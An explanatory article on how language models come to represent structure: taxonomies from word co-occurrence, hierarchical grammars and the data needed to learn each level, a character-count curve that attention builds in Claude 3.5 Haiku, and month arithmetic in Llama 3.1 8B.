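Nava and Wyart take their taxonomy from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general ones. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "bird" and "fish" are two links apart, through "animal". The theory assumes that the entries of M* depend only on this distance, through a positive kernel that decreases with distance. On Wikipedia, the average entry at distance d fits 1.967·exp(−1.235·d), so it falls by about 71% with each additional link.

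A tree might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Swapping the plant and animal branches changes no distances, and neither does swapping "bird" with "fish". This symmetry allows only two kinds of eigenvector. One kind gives the same number to all words at the same depth. The other kind belongs to a single branching point, and gives opposite numbers to matching words on its two sides and zero to every other word. Multiplying by M* keeps those zeros because each of these other words is equally far from matching words on the two sides, so their contributions cancel.

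For these seven words, the fitted kernel gives the following eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2.71 | "plant", "flower" and "tree" from "animal", "bird" and "fish" |
| 1.80 | "flower" from "tree" |
| 1.80 | "bird" from "fish" |
| 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 | general words from specific ones, in different combinations |

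The contrast between "plant" and "animal" alone would have a strength of 1.80, the same as "flower" against "tree". The broad split is stronger because it also includes the words further down. The matrix for a finer split is one corner of the matrix for a broader split, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix never lowers its largest eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart use this to prove that the main splits appear from broad to fine in any regular tree. Embeddings with few dimensions therefore lose the finest distinctions first.

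### Evidence from embeddings and language models

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, under 21 starting words such as "organism" and "cognition". They chose words to avoid multiple meanings. Splits at the same height have equal eigenvalues, so their eigenvectors can mix in real data. They therefore compared the whole space spanned by the top few eigenvectors with the predicted space. For embeddings computed from M*, the two spaces overlap much more than they do after shuffling the words.

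The same is true of the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. But each token has a single output vector regardless of context, so this match extends the theory only to another static table.

In an appendix, the researchers tested contextual representations by giving Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B a single capitalized word, such as "Animal", and recording the vector in the middle layer. The overlap was higher than for shuffled words but much lower than for the output vectors. They tried only one layer per model and one kind of prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the hierarchy fades in the middle layers or needs more context to appear.

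The theory also offers another explanation for an earlier finding. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, because changing a bird into a fish should leave it an animal. Nava and Wyart applied the same test to embeddings calculated from the fitted kernel, with no language model involved, and the refinements were again nearly perpendicular. They conclude that this organization may be useful but does not arise because it is useful. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that word counts are enough to produce the pattern. Training could still strengthen the pattern in a language model because it helps with prediction.

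### A grammar with hidden levels

A taxonomy relates the meanings of single words, but sentences have a different hierarchy, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies this hierarchy using artificial text generated by the random hierarchy model. Each text starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a short sequence, or tuple, of symbols from the level below, and further rules replace each of those until only visible tokens remain.

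Four numbers define the model:

- L, the number of levels
- s, the number of symbols in each tuple
- v, the number of different symbols at each level
- m, the number of rules for each symbol, all equally likely

A text therefore has s^L tokens. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols can produce the same tuple, so a tuple always identifies its parent. This means m can be at most v^(s−1). At that limit every tuple is allowed, all texts are equally likely, and there are no correlations to learn from.

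Here is an invented example with two levels and tuples of two:

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| WINTER | CHILLY SNOW |
| SUMMER | SULTRY WATER |
| CHILLY | "hot drink" or "cold wind" |
| SULTRY | "cold drink" or "hot wind" |
| SNOW | "then ski" or "now skate" |
| WATER | "then swim" or "now surf" |

For instance, WINTER can become "hot drink then ski" or "cold wind now skate". There are eight possible texts in all. The example is simpler than the real model, which uses one vocabulary for all positions and the same number of rules for every symbol.

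### How distant words reveal a hidden parent

Suppose a network has to predict the last word. The nearest word, "then", narrows the choice from four words to two, "ski" and "swim". To choose between them, the network needs the season, which only the first pair of words reveals.

The network never sees the labels CHILLY and SULTRY, but it could recover them from correlations. "Hot drink" begins a quarter of the texts and "ski" ends a quarter of them, so by chance they would appear together in one text out of 16. They actually appear together in two out of 16, an excess of 1/16. The other entries follow in the same way:

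| First pair | ski | skate | swim | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot drink | +1/16 | +1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| cold wind | +1/16 | +1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| cold drink | −1/16 | −1/16 | +1/16 | +1/16 |
| hot wind | −1/16 | −1/16 | +1/16 | +1/16 |

"Hot drink" and "cold wind" have identical rows, so they belong in the same group, although they share no words and never appear in the same text. Grouping tuples by their rows works because a tuple affects the rest of the text only through its parent. Tuples with the same parent therefore have the same correlations with every token outside them, and tuples with different parents usually have different correlations because the rules are random.

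Single words would not be enough here. "Hot" appears equally often in winter and summer texts, so its correlation with each of the four last words is zero. Adding up one vector per word doesn't help either, because the two winter pairs together contain the same four words as the two summer pairs. If both winter pairs had the same sum, and both summer pairs did too, those two sums would be equal. The example is extreme, since single tokens in the random hierarchy model usually keep some correlation with distant ones. But Cagnetta and Wyart point out that even in that model, a linear map can't in general give the same output to all tuples with the same parent. A network therefore needs a nonlinear step to group them.

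After grouping the pairs, we can replace each pair with its group's label, which makes the text half as long. In a text with more levels, the labels also form pairs. Comparing how these pairs correlate with a more distant word reveals the symbols one level up. Repeating this step recovers the grammar one level at a time, and a deep network could do this in successive layers.

### How much data each level needs

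Correlations weaken with distance, and a limited training set can only measure the stronger ones. Cagnetta and Wyart calculate both effects. Let ℓ be the level of the lowest hidden symbol from which two tokens both descend, and let ρ = m/v^(s−1) be the share of all tuples that the rules allow. For large vocabularies, the typical difference between the actual and chance probability of a pair of tokens is

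C(ℓ) = √[(1 − ρ) / (v³·m^(2ℓ−1))]

Each extra level divides the correlation by m and multiplies the distance by s, so the correlation falls roughly as t^(−β) over long distances t, with β = log m / log s.

With N training texts, random sampling produces errors of about 1/(v√N) in the measured correlations. A correlation becomes visible when it exceeds this noise, which happens at

N(ℓ) = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − ρ)

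Apart from the factor 1 − ρ, this counts the choices that lead to two particular tokens. There are v possible common ancestors, m rules for the ancestor, and m² combinations of rules at each further level, because the two branches expand separately.

The researchers tested transformers on a grammar with three levels, pairs, 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, for which the formulas give these values:

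| Level of common ancestor | Distance from last token | Typical correlation | Texts needed | Average number of possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0017 | 341 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 0.00021 | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4–7 | 0.000026 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

Correlations between a whole tuple and a distant token are smaller by a factor of √m, but the noise is smaller by the same factor, so the thresholds stay the same. At the first threshold, a network can use only the last token's immediate neighbor, much as transformers learn adjacent-word statistics early in training. From the second threshold on, it can group the neighboring pairs by their hidden parents.

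Each level requires 64 times as much data as the one before, but still far less than memorizing whole texts would, since this grammar can produce about 67 million of them. For a given grammar, the data needed grows as a power of the context length if the network uses the hidden symbols, and exponentially if it counts complete sequences.

### What the experiments on networks test

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on different amounts of text from this grammar. The loss fell in steps as the training set grew, and both the training-set sizes at which it fell and the levels it reached roughly matched the predictions. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the expected step. The transformers had only attention layers, because adding MLPs, normalization and residual connections made no difference to performance on this task.

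The results show that transformers use longer contexts when the theory predicts they have enough data, but they don't show what each layer represents. To study that, the researchers used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighboring positions. Their four-layer network merges two positions at a time, matching the grammar's tree exactly.

They then changed the input in two ways. The first change replaced a hidden symbol with another. The second kept the symbol but redrew the rule that expands it, which is like replacing "hot drink" with "cold wind". A layer that represents only the hidden symbol should respond only to the first change. With little training data, the layers responded about equally to both. As the training set grew, the higher layers stopped responding to the second change, at about the same training-set sizes as the steps in the loss. Only layers above the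 level of the changed symbol became insensitive to it, as expected if undoing a rule takes a nonlinear step.

This is direct evidence that successive layers can learn successive levels. But the convolutional network is wired so that each layer receives tuples of the right size in the right places, whereas attention can reach any earlier position in a single layer. A transformer might therefore spread one level over several layers or handle two in one. The convolutional network also applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one pair transfers to all the others. The researchers suggest this is why it reached the third step with less data than predicted.

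A stronger test would make the same two changes to the trained transformers' input. The group has continued to study artificial hierarchical languages in a 2025 paper comparing transformers with convolutional networks and in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026).

The theory also doesn't prove that training finds this solution. Cagnetta and Wyart derive the correlations and data thresholds from the grammar, then argue that a network could use the correlations to recover the hidden symbols. They say a proof would require a description of how deep networks train on hierarchical data, which they don't have.

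### From artificial grammars to real text

Real text doesn't come from a fixed tree, but correlations between its tokens also weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore conjectured that the amount of training data limits how much context a language model can use. They tested this on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token.

In Shakespeare, correlations fall with distance t as t^(−1.4). Sampling noise falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, so using a context of length t should take an amount of data proportional to t^2.8. Doubling the context would require about seven times as much data. For Wikipedia the exponent is about 3.1, so doubling the context would require about 8.6 times as much. In both cases, the loss of transformers with different context lengths levels off where these exponents predict. The experiments measured losses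 and correlations but not internal vectors, so they support the link between the amount of data and context length, but not the claim about how layers group phrases.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use this link to predict how quickly the loss falls as the training set grows. They need two properties of the text. One is β, which describes how correlations weaken with distance. The other is γ, which describes how much a longer context helps. With n earlier tokens available, the remaining uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). Since a training set of N tokens makes contexts up to about N^(1/2β) usable, the loss above its minimum should fall as

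N^(−γ/2β)

The prediction agrees well with the learning curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories and WikiText-103. The measured γ is 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText-103, so doubling the usable context removes about 20% of the excess loss on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText-103. The formula has no adjustable parameters, but the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers because most long contexts are too rare to estimate it by counting words.

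In this theory, Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network quickly learns to make good use of whatever context its data allow. They expect this assumption to hold for a class of deep networks but not for shallow ones, which would need too much data to handle long contexts. The formula predicts the loss but does not describe what any layer represents.

### Clusters instead of curves

In the random hierarchy model, a series of tables replaces M*. In the first table, each row is a tuple of visible tokens and each column is a more distant token. In the next, the rows are tuples of hidden symbols. The context-token matrix was limited because most long contexts occur only once and, in that matrix, have nothing in common. The tables help with this because short phrases recur often enough to compare, and once a network has grouped them, two long texts that share no words can have the same higher-level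 description. The rule for merging phrases comes from correlations in the text, so finding it doesn't require a trained network.

The predicted geometry is a set of clusters. Phrases with the same parent should have the same vector in a high enough layer, however different they look, and each further layer should merge these clusters into larger ones. Because the rules are random, the clusters have no particular order, so nothing in the model would arrange the months in a ring.

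The two theories could be combined. Suppose there were twelve hidden symbols, one for each month, and the correlation between a phrase and a distant word depended only on how far apart their months were in the year. Phrases about December would still gather at one point, but the similarities between the twelve points would form a circulant matrix, and the points would lie on a ring. By a similar argument, replacing the year with a taxonomy would arrange the clusters by broad and fine categories. Neither Nava and Wyart nor Cagnetta and Wyart work out such a model.

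Natural language also breaks the rule that a tuple has only one parent. "May" can be a month or a verb, and "cold drink" can appear in a story set in January. A network therefore has to use the rest of the text to estimate how likely each possible parent is, rather than assign each phrase to a fixed cluster. A transformer does the same when it tracks beliefs about a hidden source. The network's vectors could then lie between the clusters.

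## Counting characters in a line, a curve that attention builds

Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. A transformer has to track the number of characters since the last line break to predict where such a line ends. This count is not a word, so M* has no row for it.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, solves this problem. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

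For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually places the breaks correctly.

### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers averaged Haiku's layer 2 vectors over all tokens with the same count. This gives one vector for each count from 1 to 150, much as type centroids give one vector for each word. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.

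Two interventions show that Haiku uses this curve. When the researchers removed the curve's main directions from an early layer, the loss rose sharply only at positions where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt. At the last two tokens, in three neighboring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count. Changing only the six coordinates of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

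### How attention adds up lengths

Haiku's embedding table already contains information about token length. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14, and found that the averages formed a rippled circle. The heads in the first layers then have to combine the lengths of the tokens on the current line.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to do this. The head gives a fixed attention weight α to each token since the last line break, and the rest of its attention to the line break itself. The tokens' values all point in the same direction, each proportional to its token's length in characters, and the line break's value is zero. The head's output is α times the number of characters in the line. With α = 0.05, the 42 characters above give 2.1. This works for up to 20 tokens; beyond that, the weights would add up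 to more than one.

The heads in Haiku use a rougher method. At the start of a line, a head attends only to the last line break. After a number of tokens that differs between heads, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens. One head in the first layer makes this change after about four tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds evidence for character counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. Once its attention has left the line break, the line is probably about eight tokens long, so it adds evidence for a count of about 40. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

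The combined output of five such heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The researchers left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much as they do.

Averaging attention by word type, as Adler and colleagues do, would lose most of this information, because the count depends on where the last line break was.

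### Why several heads are needed

A single head can't bend the curve much. Its output is a weighted average of values, so if those values have little curvature, the output also has little. In Haiku's first layer, the output of each important head stays close to a straight line as the count grows.

The sum can still curve because the heads respond to different ranges of counts. Suppose one head's output grows from count 0 to 15, a second head's from 15 to 30, and a third's from 30 to 45, each in its own direction. As the count rises, the sum moves in the first direction, then the second, then the third. If the ranges overlap, the corners are rounded. The heads in the next layer receive these curved inputs, so their outputs also curve, and adding them makes the count estimate more precise.

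### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, on a second curve much like the first. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves to compute how much room is left on the line.

A single circle is enough to show how the comparison works. Put the count i at angle ωi and the width k at angle ωk, where ω is the angle between neighboring numbers. If the head's query and key matrices rotate the count by an additional angle ωm, the inner product is

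cos(ω(k − i − m))

This is largest when k − i = m, that is, when m characters remain. It depends only on k − i, so the same head works for every line width. If the count were a single number rather than a point on a curve, the inner product would be proportional to i·k, which keeps growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

The researchers tested this on directions they had trained to detect each count and each width. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count and the best-matching width is at most about 0.25. Applying a boundary head's matrices brings the cosine close to 1, with each count matching a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

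A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. For example, one head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses about three at a time, each with a different rotation, and the sum of their outputs separates every count of remaining characters in the relevant range. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in this sum.

### Whether the next word fits

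Haiku also has to predict the next word and its length. About nine tenths of the way through the network, it represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't, just as a diagonal line on a graph separates points where x is larger than y from points where it is smaller. On real text, a boundary computed from average vectors scores a true line break higher than another position 91% of the time.

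Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and many also drew attention away from the line break.

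Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated parts of the study on open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to bring its count vectors closer to an ideal helix. This reduced the model's average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3 without training it on the correct outputs. Ordinary training on those outputs reduced the error to 4.6.

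### Why the curve has ripples

In Haiku, nearby character counts have similar vectors. As the distance between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this pattern to packing many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

The 150 counts would be easier to tell apart if each count's vector resembled only those of its close neighbors and was perpendicular to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but in six the vectors have to share directions, and the best approximation adds unwanted similarities that rise and fall with the distance between counts. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbors on either side and repels all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern of similarities.

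The theory based on word counts also explains ripples as higher-frequency waves. Its argument from circulant matrices applies whenever similarity depends only on distance around a ring, whether the similarities come from co-occurrence or from a need to tell values apart. The two accounts therefore predict the same waves but differ in what determines their relative strengths.

Haiku's curve fits the wave description better than it fits the simulation in one respect. A boundary head has to slide the whole curve along itself with a single matrix. A matrix can do this to a curve made of waves by rotating each cosine–sine pair by its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curves from their simulation don't generally allow it. Pure waves fit the average vectors almost as well as the principal components do, explaining at most 10% less of the variance. The fit is imperfect partly because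 Haiku distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones, so the similarity between two counts doesn't depend only on how far apart they are.

### A kernel for counts from text

We could still try to derive the similarities from text, because we can compute the character count at each position. A table of next tokens would not be enough, because some different counts would have nearly the same row. In a document with 80-character lines, for example, a line break is very unlikely after either 10 or 40 characters. The table would have to record how far away the next line break is, much as a belief state covers everything that follows instead of just the next token.

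Suppose each line ends with 0 to 5 unused characters, all equally likely. At 30 characters into a 50-character line, the break is 15 to 20 characters away. At 31 characters, it is 14 to 19 away. These ranges share five of their six values. Counts d apart share 6 − d values, and counts six or more apart share none. The similarity between two rows therefore depends only on how far apart their counts are, and word lengths determine how quickly it falls.

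This narrow kernel distributes the variance very differently from the exponential kernel in the months example. The table shows the shares of variance for 150 values on a ring, a simplification that ignores the ends of the line.

| Kernel | One cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles | Higher frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as for the months | 59% | 16% | 7% | 18% |
| Narrow, from the distance to the line break | 8% | 8% | 8% | 76% |

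The narrow kernel puts only 24% of the variance in three frequencies, which take up six dimensions, while Haiku's top six components capture 95%. If this kernel is roughly right, Haiku represents only a small part of it. Limited space could explain this, as in the packing account, but a word-count theory with limited dimensions would also drop the weaker waves.

Errors in counting could also explain the difference. Probes after layer 1 are off by about 5 characters. If Haiku's own estimates vary that much, averaging over them leaves 98% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 150 characters, but only 45% for one that repeats every 25. Between layers 0 and 3, the similarities become more sharply peaked and the ripples stronger. More accurate counting would produce this change, but a fixed table of text statistics doesn't predict it.

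Measuring the kernel in real text would test whether it gives the right strengths. Even a good match might not identify the cause, since word lengths also determine how precisely a model needs to count. A better experiment would keep the text statistics fixed by training small transformers on identical text, but penalize misplaced line breaks more heavily in some of them. Stronger ripples in those models would favor the packing account, provided the models didn't also count more accurately.

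### Months as ordinary numbers

In Haiku, the shape of the curve is part of the computation, because the boundary heads rotate it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses addition for months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around the month circle.

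Llama's mistakes already suggest this. With offsets of up to 24 months, it is always right when the answer falls in the same calendar year, as in "three months after June". When the answer falls after December, its accuracy drops to 55%. On a circle, passing December would be no different from passing any other month.

To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues searched for directions in the residual stream that carry a single variable, such as the starting month. They copied each vector's component along these directions from one prompt into another, and adjusted the directions until Llama's answer changed as expected. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

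Eight directions were enough for the months. Just before the MLP of layer 18, copying the starting month at the last token had the expected effect in 93% of tests, and copying the offset did in 98%. After this MLP, copying the starting month succeeded less often, by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer now worked 85% of the time. The MLP appears to combine the two inputs. A month circle is present at the starting month's token in all layers, but the researchers could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

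They then copied activations between different tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". This transfer worked for months, weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, not 2. This worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as successes. Llama also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both correspond to September.

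The sums lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 instead of 12. On a circle with a period of 10, 14 is in the same place as 4, and a circle with a period of 20 separates them. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using only addition problems. Moving the activations to a different number on these circles also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, though the researchers had to enlarge the coordinates tenfold.

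In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of the units, perform most of this computation. Many of them multiply a value read from one input by a value read from the other. Adding angles requires such products, since cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b. The table shows Llama's accuracy when the researchers switched off these neurons, and when they switched off all the others in the same MLP. The offsets cover one full cycle.

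| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

This changes how we should interpret the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who intervened on month circles and concluded that models compute with them. Moving a month along its circle changes which month the model reads, so the answer would change even if the model adds numbers instead of rotating the circle. Word statistics may well explain the circle at the input, but the co-occurrence of calendar words gives no reason to expect circles with a period of 10 at layer 18.

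The study covers one model and only questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues don't explain how Llama converts 14 to February, and they found an unexplained shift in how it numbers the weekdays.

Todd and colleagues found another gap. On a harder set of month questions, with sums of up to 96, Llama was right 36.3% of the time. Training its internal circles toward an ideal shape raised this to 73.3%, about as much as training on the correct answers did. But when they copied only the improved circle coordinates back into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most, so the training must also have changed something outside the circles.
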